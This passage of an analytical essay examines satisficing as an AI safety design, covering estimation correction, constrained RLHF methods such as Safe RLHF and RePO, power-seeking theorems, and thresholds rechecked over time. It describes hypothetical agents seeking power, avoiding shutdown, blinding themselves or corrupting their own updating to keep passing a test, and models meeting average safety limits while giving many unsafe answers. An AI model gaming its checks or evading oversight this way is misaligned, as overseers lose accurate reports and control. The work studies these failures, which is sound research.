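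The error may also affect a satisficer more than a maximizer. A maximizer that overestimates all its options equally still picks the right one, but a satisficer compares its estimate with a fixed number, so the same overestimation can make it accept an option that should fail.

#### The Bayesian correction

The remedy is to apply the formula before comparing a policy with the threshold. In the example, an estimate of 24 becomes 12, which is below the threshold of 20. An estimate has to reach 40 for the corrected value to reach 20, and only about one policy in 430 has an estimate that high.

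When every estimate is equally noisy, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so a maximizer becomes less optimistic but makes the same choice. The correction does change which policies a satisficer accepts. When some estimates are noisier than others, it can also change the ranking, and so the maximizer's choice. Suppose the agent estimates that a familiar delivery route is worth 21 boxes, with a standard error of 2, and that an exotic new plan is worth 60, with a standard error of 20. With the same bell curve of true values, the corrected estimates are about 20.2 for the route and 12 for the plan. The route passes, but the plan fails even though its original estimate was nearly three times as high.

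This tendency is desirable in a safety rule because the agent will usually have the least evidence about its most unusual policies. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) develops a more flexible version for analysing experiments. It also places a bell curve on the true effects, but the curve's width can vary between experiments, so the method can pull some estimates towards the average more strongly than others.

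The correction needs a reasonable starting assumption about the true values. If unfamiliar policies were really worth −30 boxes on average, and the agent assumed 0, it would correct an estimate of 24 to 12 when it should have corrected it to −3. An agent that invents strange policies may have little experience to learn the right average from.

The correction also doesn't deal with uncounted harm. Extreme does deliver 1,000 boxes, so a better estimate of its box count changes nothing. In principle, the designers could treat the box count itself as a noisy estimate of what they care about and shrink it in the same way. High scores would then count for less, because some would reflect the gap between the count and what people want. But the designers would need to know roughly how large that gap tends to be, and for a policy such as Extreme, it could be far larger than ordinary experience with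 delivery routes would suggest.

Finally, correcting the average perfectly does not rule out wild gambles, because the test still applies only to the average. Once the agent knows the exact expected utility of the 89% Wreck mixture, that mixture passes.

### Limits on average cost in language models

A plain satisficer has no particular reason to choose a bad policy that still meets its threshold. An agent that maximizes some *other* quantity subject to that threshold may well have a reason, since giving up expected utility above the threshold may let it gain more of the other quantity. Some methods for training language models have this structure.

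Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that score highly on a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and a single score may fail to separate them. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harmfulness. Training maximizes the average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model, while keeping the average cost at or below a limit.

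If we define utility as minus the cost, the condition is a threshold on expected utility. The trained model satisfices on safety and maximizes helpfulness.

Developers would presumably prefer to keep every answer below the limit, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks because it restricts the cost of every possible response. Many methods therefore limit the average cost instead.

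*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) named the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts under an average cost limit of 0. One answer has a cost of −10 (very safe) and the other has a cost of 5 (unsafe). The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit. The mixing formula shows that a model giving only these two kinds of answer could meet the limit with up to two thirds of its answers unsafe.

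Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before taking the average. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so an extremely safe answer can no longer make up for an unsafe one. The rectified average is zero only if every answer the model has any chance of giving is within the limit. Capping the delivery agent's boxes at 20 *before* averaging excluded the mixture of Extreme and Idle for the same reason. During training, RePO optimizes only for helpfulness on answers that are already within the limit, and adds a penalty for cost on the rest.

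Peng and colleagues tested the method on two small language models by current standards, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. They gave each trained model test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and scored the answers with the same cost model used in training. The change in helpfulness is relative to the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost (limit 0) | Answers within the limit | Change in helpfulness |
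|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Supervised only | 7.51 | 41.59% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |

Under Safe RLHF, Llama 3.2-3B had an average cost well below the limit, but nearly one answer in four exceeded it. Under SACPO, which also limits the average cost, Alpaca-7B averaged −8.32, but about 19% of its answers exceeded the limit.

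Peng and colleagues' second judge, GPT-4o, was stricter. On test prompts that included many openly malicious instructions, it rated 51.16% of answers from the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B as safe, compared with 72.03% for RePO.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues tested compensation more directly by selecting training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Because the average was already low enough, Safe RLHF put little pressure on the model to become safer, and its safety didn't improve. Near the end of training, across five random seeds, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

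These results show that a language model can meet a limit on average cost while giving many unsafe answers, but they are weaker evidence that averaging explains the whole difference between the two methods. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as isolating the effect of removing negative costs, but on Llama 3.2-3B they also used a higher learning rate for RePO than for Safe RLHF. RePO reduced the average cost as well. RePO on Llama 3.2-3B and Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B had almost the same average cost and share of answers within the limit, which suggests that some of RePO's advantage comes from stronger overall pressure towards safety.

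*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that separates the average from the share of safe answers more clearly. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. RAD sorts both sets of costs from lowest to highest, measures how much the trained model improves at each position, and requires the weighted sum of these improvements to reach a set amount. Different weights emphasize different parts of the distribution.

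They trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small language model, with seven sets of weights and three random seeds for each. The starting model gave safe answers 55% of the time, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. A version of RAD weighted by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which counts only the highest-cost answers, reached 97%. Its average cost was still higher than Safe RLHF's, so judging by the average would make it the less safe model even though it gave fewer unsafe answers. It also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness.

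Of the other versions, four reached between 94% and 96%. The version with equal weights, which is the closest to a limit on the average, reached 92%, about the same as Safe RLHF. A version that focused on one position in the distribution reached only 88% and varied widely between seeds. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version's answer in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, with the rest tied. This difference is small compared with the variation between seeds, which was about 7 percentage points for each figure.

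Researchers in the same field have also tried to deal with estimation error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a test that provides this guarantee with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists both this method and RAD as successors to Safe RLHF, but they solve different problems. As Chittepu and colleagues describe it, the high-confidence test still concerns the expected cost. With enough samples, the model in the two-prompt illustration would pass, because its average cost is −2.5.

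## How does the description of the options change what is chosen?

A satisficer can change its choice when its designers describe the same options differently. They might list one plan as several, reorder the plans, count boxes from a different starting point, or express the threshold as a percentage of the best plan. Any of these changes can determine whether the delivery agent follows Plain or Extreme. A maximizer is much less sensitive, because a strictly best policy stays best under almost any description.

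### Counting the options

If the delivery agent picks at random between Plain and Extreme with equal probability, it follows Extreme half the time. Now suppose the designers notice that the agent could carry out Extreme by nine different routes, and they list each route as a separate policy. The agent's abilities haven't changed, but nine of the ten policies that pass are now versions of Extreme, so it does grave harm with probability 9/10. In general, if the list has m versions of Plain and k versions of Extreme, the agent follows Extreme with probability k / (m + k).

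No list of options is obviously correct. The designers could merge all policies that deliver the same number of boxes, but this would merge Plain with a policy that delivers 20 boxes by driving through crowds, and the agent would still have to choose between the two. If they instead kept every distinguishable policy separate, versions of complicated plans would far outnumber versions of simple ones. For example, if Extreme involves ten decisions between two equally good streets and Plain involves none, Extreme has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and the agent chooses one of them with a probability of about 99.9%.

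Policies that vary continuously have the same problem. Suppose the agent has to drive 100 km at a steady speed between 20 and 100 km/h, and anything above 50 km/h is dangerous. If it draws its speed uniformly from that range, it drives dangerously 62.5% of the time. If it draws its journey time uniformly from one to five hours, it drives dangerously 25% of the time, although the two ranges describe the same journeys. A base distribution, meaning a trusted probability distribution over actions, would replace this arbitrary choice of weights.

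A maximizer that knows every expected utility follows Extreme with probability 1, whether the list has one version of it or nine. The number of versions can still affect the choice if options tie or if the maximizer's estimates contain errors. If Extreme were actually worth 10 boxes, and the maximizer estimated each of the nine routes with an independent error of standard deviation 10, the highest estimate would average about 25, above Plain's 20.

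### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, study a satisficer that picks uniformly in this way. Its options are *outcome lotteries*, each of which gives a probability for every possible outcome. Let C be the finite set of lotteries the agent can bring about, X some part of C, and u the utility function. The chance that the agent picks something from X is

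Satisficeₜ(X, C | u) = (number of lotteries in X with expected utility ≥ t) / (number of lotteries in C with expected utility ≥ t)

or 0 if nothing in C reaches t.

This definition doesn't settle how to count Extreme. If an outcome records only how many boxes arrive, the nine routes produce the same lottery, so C contains it once and Extreme has a probability of 1/2. If an outcome also records the streets, the nine routes produce nine separate lotteries in C, and Extreme has a probability of 9/10.

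Their theorem concerns what such an agent does across many utility functions. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing one of its inputs can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another. For example, a procedure might take a number from 1 to 6 and choose from group A if the number is 1 and from group B otherwise. Changing the 1 to any other number redirects the procedure from A to B, so five inputs lead to B and only one leads to A. A procedure that chooses from A whatever its input is not retargetable.

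For a satisficer, the input is the utility function. Turner and Tadepalli's main example comes from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. Group A contains only the ghost, and group B contains the two fruits. Turner and Tadepalli call choosing from B power-seeking, because a living player keeps more options open than a dead one. In the same sense, the delivery agent would be seeking power if it avoided being switched off in the morning.

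The permutation argument runs as follows:

1. Take any utility function and write out every way of reassigning its values among the outcomes. The values 10, 5 and 0 give six utility functions, which together form an *orbit*.
2. Pick any function in the orbit that makes the agent likelier to end at the ghost than at a fruit. Call the two chances a and b, with a greater than b.
3. Swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's. The agent looks only at utilities, so the cherry now has the chance a. The ghost has the chance that the cherry used to have, which was at most b. The agent has become likelier to end at a fruit.
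4. Swap the ghost's utility with the apple's instead. The agent again becomes likelier to end at a fruit.
5. A swap with the cherry leaves the cherry as the likeliest outcome, and a swap with the apple leaves the apple, so nothing gets counted twice. The functions that favour a fruit are therefore at least twice as numerous as those that favour the ghost.

The argument never assumes that the agent maximizes. For a satisficer with t = 3, Turner and Tadepalli give these results:

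| Utility of one fruit | Utility of the other fruit | Utility of the ghost | Chance of a fruit | Chance of the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ½ | ½ |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | ½ | ½ |

Of the six permutations, two favour a fruit, four are ties, and none favours the ghost. According to the paper's caption, two-thirds favour a fruit. That is correct for the other three decision rules it covers, but for this satisficer the share is one-third. The theorem still holds, because it requires at least twice as many permutations to favour a fruit as favour the ghost, and here the counts are two and zero.

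Suppose B contains n *copies* of A, meaning that n different relabellings, each of which only swaps outcomes in pairs, turn A into part of B while leaving the other copies and all of C unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit, the utility functions that make the satisficer more likely to choose from B than from A are then at least n times as numerous as those that do the opposite. The same is true if one permutes a probability distribution over utility functions instead of a single utility function.

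The comparison ignores ties, so the theorem can hold trivially. With a threshold above 10, the satisficer in the table accepts nothing, so no function favours a fruit or the ghost, and the theorem holds because 0 is at least twice 0. With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 passes, so the satisficer behaves like a maximizer. Four functions then favour a fruit and two favour the ghost.

The average chance of a fruit over the six rows of the table is more informative. It is ⅔, the same as for a maximizer, and by symmetry any threshold up to 10 gives the same average. So if all six utility functions were equally likely, a lower threshold would not make the agent more likely to accept the ghost.

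It isn't enough for B to contain more options than A. Suppose going right led only to two gambles, one with a 30% chance of the cherry and a 70% chance of the apple, and the other with these chances reversed. Relabelling the outcomes can't turn the certainty of meeting the ghost into a gamble between fruits, so B contains no copy of A. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. With a threshold of 8, the satisficer chooses the ghost in four of them, even though B has twice as many options.

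The number of copies, n, also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores rooms full of traps and treasure. If an outcome is the exact picture on the screen after 1,000 steps, far more pictures are possible outside the first room than inside it, so n is very large for a maximizer. They also consider a learning algorithm that can explore four rooms, with a reward that depends only on the items the player holds. In that case, swapping the value of a key with the value of a sword shows only that at least as many of the reward functions they consider favour leaving the first room as favour staying.

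#### Is the counting meaningful?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence. His main target is a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal policies, but he expects many of his criticisms to apply to its successors. In the 2021 theorem, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state that leads nowhere else. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in, where it might count sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

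Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They can accept the result, in which case designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument against shutdown depended on that number.

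The second reply seems better to me, but it means the defenders now need evidence about which differences between outcomes would affect a real agent's utility. They can't get that by counting states.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values rather than on permutations of them. The objection clearly holds for the delivery agent, because swapping the utilities of Idle and Extreme gives a function that awards 1,000 for delivering nothing, and nobody trying to count boxes would write that by mistake. It has less force when training produces the utility function and nobody knows exactly what the agent values. Even then, the theorem doesn't show that all the permutations are equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli themselves say their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

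#### Heitzig's reply

Turner had claimed in an earlier post that no clever scheme based on expected utility escapes these tendencies. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician who works with Dima and Fischer on non-maximizing agents, accepted that the argument applies to satisficers that choose at random, but he saw no formal proof of the broader claim. He suspected that the broader claim tacitly assumed uniformly random choice and so didn't apply to his own designs. He wants agents to choose among acceptable policies by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power or control the agent has at each step, partly because unsafe policies might be too common for random choice to avoid them.

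Turner and Tadepalli prove a theorem that doesn't assume uniform choice. It covers any rule whose probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities, such as always taking the acceptable option with the *lowest* expected utility and breaking ties evenly.

Heitzig's conclusion still holds, however, because a safety criterion uses information other than expected utility. Suppose the Pac-Man player rates the ghost as the safest outcome, since a dead player can do no damage, and takes the safest outcome that passes. With t = 3, the ghost passes in four rows of the table, so the player ends there in four rows and reaches a fruit in only two, which reverses the tendency.

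This works because the safety ratings stay attached to the right outcomes when we permute the utilities. If we permute the ratings too, the player again reaches a fruit in four rows out of six. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to explicit criteria, but the worry that there are many more ways to get a goal wrong than right applies to them too.

### The order of the list

If an agent stops at the first acceptable option, its choice depends on the order of the options but not on how many there are. Rubinstein and Salant (2006) analyse rules of this type in *A model of choice from lists*. Their satisficer goes through a list and takes the first option that meets a threshold, or the last option if none does.

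With t = 20, the delivery agent chooses Plain from the list "Idle, Plain, Extreme" but Extreme from "Idle, Extreme, Plain", so whoever writes the list controls the choice. If the agent takes suggestions from customers or websites, an outsider who wants it to follow a particular acceptable plan only has to get that plan listed before any other acceptable one.

The choice also depends on what the agent does when no option passes. If the designers set t at 2,000 boxes, no option on the list "Idle, Plain, Extreme" passes, and an agent that then takes the last option chooses Extreme. Taking the last option may suit a job seeker who can't go back to earlier offers, but the designers of a powerful agent would do better to make Idle the default.

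Rubinstein and Salant show that their satisficer is equivalent to a maximizer with many ties. It treats all satisfactory options as equally good and all unsatisfactory ones as equally bad, as the step function g does. It then picks from the better class available and breaks the tie by position, taking the first satisfactory option or, if there are none, the last unsatisfactory one. An ordinary maximizer also needs some way to break ties, and might use the order of the list, but Plain and Extreme differ by 980 boxes, so it doesn't treat them as tied. The satisficer does, because its rule ignores that difference.

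If the order of the list stays fixed, deleting an option that the satisficer didn't choose never changes its choice. The satisficer can also split the list into two consecutive parts, choose from each, and then choose between the two winners, and the result will be the same as choosing from the whole list. Rubinstein and Salant prove that these two properties are equivalent. The rules that have them are exactly those that maximize some ranking and break each tie by taking the first or the last of the tied options.

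The nine routes of Extreme therefore change the choice if even one of them comes before Plain, and otherwise make no difference.

Shuffling the list would stop any option from benefiting from its position, but the choice would again depend on how the options are counted. If Plain and the nine routes of Extreme come in a random order, each is equally likely to come first, so the agent follows Extreme with probability 9/10. Judging by how people choose, a haphazard search wouldn't be uniform. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 people at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal, with seven arbitrarily numbered papers to choose from and time to read three. About 79% chose to read paper 1, but only 14% chose paper 5.

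Simple rules may depend on order for a general reason. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant models a decision maker as an automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, and measures a rule's complexity by the number of states it needs. He proves that any rule simpler than utility maximization shows framing effects, meaning that the presentation of the options affects the choice. He also finds that the best compromises between high utility and low complexity are satisficing procedures that depend on history. This justifies order dependence better for a person with limited attention than for a machine that could easily remember the best policy it had seen.

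### Scale and baseline

The unit and the zero point of a utility function are matters of convention. If a is positive, the function U′ = aU + b ranks all policies, including gambles, exactly as U does:

E[U′ | π] = a · E[U | π] + b

If U′ = aU + b, with a > 0, a maximizer behaves the same with U′ as with U. A satisficer does so only if the designers also change its threshold from t to at + b.

Suppose the designers start counting in dozens of boxes but mistakenly leave t at 20. Plain, the safe policy, now has a utility of about 1.7 and fails, while Extreme, the dangerous one, has a utility of about 83 and passes. If they instead count in kilograms and a box weighs 5 kg, delivering four boxes is enough to meet the threshold.

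Such mistakes are easy to spot when the utility function counts boxes, but harder when it is learned. When a reward model is fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, the fit usually depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the fit. If developers retrain the model, the same threshold may represent a different standard.

The zero point of U determines whether doing nothing is acceptable. Suppose other couriers deliver 50 boxes a day in the same city. If U counts only the boxes that the agent adds, Idle scores 0 and fails. If U counts all the boxes delivered in the city, Idle scores 50, Plain scores 70 and Extreme scores 1,050. With t still at 20, Idle now passes. The agent could also prevent 30 of the other couriers' deliveries and still pass. A maximizer chooses Extreme under either count.

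Raising the threshold to 70 corrects the problem as long as the other couriers always deliver 50 boxes. On a day when they deliver only 10, Plain brings the city's total to 30 and fails, while Extreme brings it to 1,010 and passes. To avoid this, the agent needs to estimate each day how many boxes would arrive if it did nothing.

Counting the boxes that the agent *carries* ranks the policies differently, rather than just moving the zero point of the old utility function, so it can change a maximizer's behaviour as well as a satisficer's. For example, if the agent takes 20 boxes off another courier's van and delivers them itself, it carries 20 boxes but adds none.

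### Relative thresholds

Designers can avoid the problem of units by setting the threshold at a percentage of the best available expected utility, similar to Slote's suggestion about the most good an agent could do. Doubling every utility then doubles the threshold too, so the same policies pass. But the threshold depends on the *menu*, the set of policies available.

Suppose the threshold t is 90% of the best policy's expected utility. If the menu contains only Idle and Plain, t is 18 and Plain passes. If the agent then discovers Extreme, t rises to 900, so the safe policy, Plain, now fails and only the dangerous one, Extreme, passes.

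With a fixed threshold of 20, the same discovery adds Extreme to the acceptable set and leaves Plain in it. Whether a policy passes a fixed threshold depends only on that policy, so new options can't make old ones unacceptable. They can still change what the agent does, by making a random draw less likely to pick Plain or by coming before Plain on the list.

A maximizer also switches from Plain to Extreme when Extreme becomes available, so the relative threshold reproduces the behaviour that satisficing was supposed to avoid. The relative threshold also lets a policy the agent doesn't follow change its choice between the others. Suppose the agent takes the first acceptable policy on a list of two, worth 92 and 100 boxes in that order. The threshold is 90, so it takes the policy worth 92. If a policy worth 110 is added at the end of the list, the threshold rises to 99 and the agent takes the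 policy worth 100. Ties aside, a maximizer would either switch to the added policy or keep its original choice.

One advantage of a relative threshold is that the agent's slack grows less as it becomes more capable. With Extreme available, the slack is 100 boxes instead of 980, which restricts mixtures exactly as a fixed threshold of 900 would.

A percentage threshold also depends on where zero utility is set. Suppose U counts all the boxes delivered in the city, and other couriers deliver 1,000. Idle then scores 1,000 and Plain scores 1,020. If Plain is the best the agent can do, the 90% threshold is 918, so the agent can do nothing, or even prevent 82 deliveries, and still pass. When all the utilities are negative, no option passes. For example, if the best option scores −10, the threshold is −9.

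Measuring from the worst policy to the best removes the dependence on both the unit and the zero point:

t = worst + 0.9 · (best − worst)

For Idle and Plain, this again gives t = 18. But adding a policy that destroys 10,000 boxes to the menu lowers t to −982, which makes a policy that destroys 900 boxes acceptable.

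## What happens when the threshold is checked again as events unfold?

So far, the delivery agent has tested a whole policy once, before acting. Its designers could also make it repeat the test whenever something happens. Write h for everything the agent has seen so far, including the results of its own random draws. The two rules are then:

- *One-off test*: choose a policy π with E[U | π] ≥ t and follow it to the end.
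- *Repeated test*: after every h, check whether E[U | π, h] ≥ t, and choose another policy if it isn't.

U counts all the boxes delivered that day, including those delivered before the check, so t stays at 20. Plain passes both tests because its expected utility is always 20. A policy that depends on chance can pass the one-off test and later fail the repeated one.

An agent could end up rechecking its threshold without anyone intending it. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) describes an industrial planner that works out decisions for a whole period, carries out the first one, observes the result and solves the problem again from there. A satisficer built this way would apply its threshold again at every step.

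### Drawing again

The mixture of 2% Extreme and 98% Idle passes the threshold at the start, with an expected utility of 20. If the agent draws Idle, its expected utility falls to 0, so it no longer meets the threshold and has to choose again. It may choose the same mixture, which again has an expected utility of 20 before the draw. If it does this every time, the chance that it has run Extreme after n draws is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% after 10 draws, 64% after 50 and 98% after 200. If each draw takes a minute, the agent is almost certain to run Extreme within an eight-hour day.

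The large share of Idle, which made the mixture look fairly mild, only delays Extreme under the repeated test. Idle fails the test, so the agent draws again. Once it draws Extreme, which passes by 980 boxes, the agent stops and carries it out.

The repeated test changes the mixture of 89% Wreck and 11% Extreme even more. The agent notices that Wreck is worth −100 before it lights the fire, and draws again until it gets Extreme, which takes about nine draws on average. It no longer burns down depots, which U counts as a harm, but it now seizes the city's vehicles every day instead of on 11 days out of 100, and U doesn't count that harm.

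The danger that re-rolling adds depends on how the agent picks among acceptable policies. Suppose it tosses a coin between Plain and the mixture of Extreme and Idle. Under the one-off test, it follows Plain 50% of the time, Idle 49% and Extreme 1%. If it repeats the whole procedure whenever it draws Idle, it follows Plain about 98% of the time and Extreme about 2%. The chance of grave harm roughly doubles, but the agent does its job on most of the days when it would otherwise have done nothing.

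### Unlucky days and unlikely ones

Bad luck in the world can have the same effect as an unlucky draw. Suppose a careful policy delivers 24 boxes when the main road is open, which is 75% of the time, and 8 when it is closed. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 8 = 20, so it passes at the start. If the road turns out to be closed, its expected utility falls to 8. If no ordinary method can deliver more, under the repeated test the agent must follow Extreme with a probability of at least 12/992, or about 1.2%, and may follow it for certain. Under the one-off test, it can deliver 8 boxes and stop.

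But the one-off test is too lenient about rare events. Suppose the agent delivers 25 boxes on 99% of days. On the remaining 1%, its utility can be as low as −475 without bringing the average below 20, so it could burn down four depots on each of those days. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, give the example of a person who wants to limit the expected share of time they spend broke. If their chance of winning the lottery is small enough, their best policy is to squander the money if they win, because going broke afterwards barely raises that expected share.

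Repeating the test can also be more lenient than applying it only at the start. Chong and colleagues discuss a problem that Moshe Haviv published in 1996, in which an agent's expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. Half the time, the agent starts in a situation where it will spend 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it can choose between an action that earns $10 per step and another that earns $20 but leads to bad states 10% of the time. Before the agent starts, the $20 action fails the test, because ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%. If the agent avoids the first situation and the test is repeated, the same action passes, because 10% is below the limit.

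Haviv thought the agent should take the $20 action at that point, since it knows the misfortune didn't happen. He proposed requiring every run to stay within the limit. No policy can meet that requirement, because half of all runs break the limit before the agent has a choice. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect.

For the delivery agent, this would mean not demanding 20 boxes when the road is closed. The designers could set a separate threshold of 8 for those days, but they would need to foresee every kind of bad day and decide what was reasonable for each. Carpentier and colleagues describe reimposing the same limit on an expected value at each later time as a naive modelling choice, and show that the original plan then generally stops being optimal. The plan stays optimal if decisions can depend on both the agent's actual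 situation and the probabilities of all the situations it might have been in. An agent facing a closed road would have to remember that it would have delivered 24 boxes on an open one. Keeping track of all this is often too much to compute, and Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, instead adjust the target as events unfold.

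### Avoiding and seeking information

An agent that has to keep passing the test also has a reason to control what it learns. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong considered requiring an agent never to let its expected utility fall below the threshold. He argued that once the agent had reached the threshold, it would blind itself or switch itself off, because its expected utility can't fall if no more information arrives. He had tried to define a "continuously satisficing agent" himself but couldn't get it to work.

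His paperclip agent shows the problem. It is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, and otherwise it has made none, so its expected total is exactly its target of 9. If it looks, there is a 10% chance that its estimate will drop to 0, but if it never looks, the estimate stays at 9. Under the one-off test, looking would do no harm, and it would help if the agent could make more paperclips after finding none.

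One commenter on *Agents that don't become maximisers* wondered whether this might be desirable, since people may want an AI that limits itself. An agent that switches itself off after parking its van might be fairly safe, but one that covers its cameras while driving would not be.

An agent that is *below* the threshold has the opposite incentive. Suppose the delivery agent has a plan that will deliver 20 boxes with probability 3/4 and none otherwise, so its estimate is 15. It can ask for a report on whether the plan will work, which will raise the estimate to 20 with probability 3/4 or lower it to 0 with probability 1/4. If the agent only has to pass according to its own later estimate, asking for the report gives it a 75% chance of passing, compared with none if it doesn't ask. But if it follows the same plan either way, the report doesn't increase the expected number of deliveries.

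This may seem to break a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. According to this rule, people who update their beliefs correctly can't expect evidence to shift those beliefs in a particular direction on average. In fact, the report obeys it:

¾ × 20 + ¼ × 0 = 15

The rule fixes the average of the possible later estimates, but not how often they land above 20. For example, a likely rise of 5 boxes can balance an unlikely fall of 15. The same rule makes looking risky for an agent whose estimate is exactly t, because any observation that might raise the estimate might also lower it below t.

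There is a limit to how much an agent can gain in this way. If its current estimate is m, which is below t, and no news could push the estimate below L, its chance of reaching t through honest evidence is at most

(m − L) / (t − L)

With m = 15, L = 0 and t = 20, the limit is 75%, so no report or series of reports could do better than the one in the example. If the news could be as bad as −100 boxes, the limit would rise to 115/120, or about 96%, because a worse possibility can balance the good news at a lower probability.

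The agent may even prefer a worse source of information. Suppose its plan will deliver 60 boxes with probability 1/4 and otherwise none, so the estimate is again 15. With an accurate report, the plan would have only a 25% chance of passing. An informant who approves every plan that will work and two thirds of those that won't would approve this one with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. An approved plan has a one-in-three chance of working, so the estimate after approval is exactly 20, just enough to pass.

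Armstrong calls this "playing the variance". In his example, an agent wants its belief in some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a videotape would settle whether the claim is true. If the belief is already in that range, the agent should avoid the tape. If the belief is 0.3, the agent could have an incompetent observer watch the tape and describe it vaguely, which might improve the chance that the belief ends up in the range.

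A commenter suggested that the agent could cheat more directly by making itself trust a biased news source. Armstrong replied that the agent would have to make this decision while it was still unbiased, so it couldn't get around the conservation rule. His reply works if the agent judges the plan by its current, unbiased estimate, but not if the test applies to whatever estimate is in its memory later. The conservation rule covers only correct updating, so an agent that corrupted its own updating could store any estimate.

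Armstrong also points out that extra information can never hurt an agent that can modify itself beforehand, because the agent can arrange to ignore what it learns. This kind of commitment is the most obvious solution to re-rolling.

### Committing to one policy

An agent that chooses a policy once and keeps to it draws only once. It also has no reason to manipulate its later estimates, because they don't affect whether its policy meets the threshold. Committing can even help it reach targets it would miss by judging each step separately.

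BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post, illustrated this with a satisficer called Sally, who has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses the 9. If Sally takes the first offer that meets her target, she accepts the 9, so her expected total before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. Refusing the 9 would raise the expected total to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

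BruceyB concluded that Sally would rewrite herself as a maximizer before the show. This supported the main claim of Armstrong's post, that becoming a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficer able to modify itself to reach its target. But as another commenter noted, Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she already chooses whole strategies. Armstrong took the example to show that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would often behave like a maximizer anyway. Sally does so only because her target equals the best total she can expect, and with a target of 8.5 she could take the 9.

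#### Resolute choice

Decision theorists have studied this kind of commitment in people. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* explains it with Peter Hammond's example of someone deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and would least like to become an addict. But once they start, they will prefer to continue.

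- A *myopic* chooser plans to stop, changes their mind and becomes an addict.
- A *sophisticated* chooser foresees this and never starts.
- A *resolute* chooser starts, and then stops as planned despite wanting to continue.

In the delivery example, a myopic satisficer picks the mixture of Extreme and Idle and draws again when it gets Idle. A sophisticated one foresees that it won't accept Idle, so it rejects the mixture, although it may still choose Plain or Extreme. A resolute one draws once and accepts the result, so it stays idle 98% of the time.

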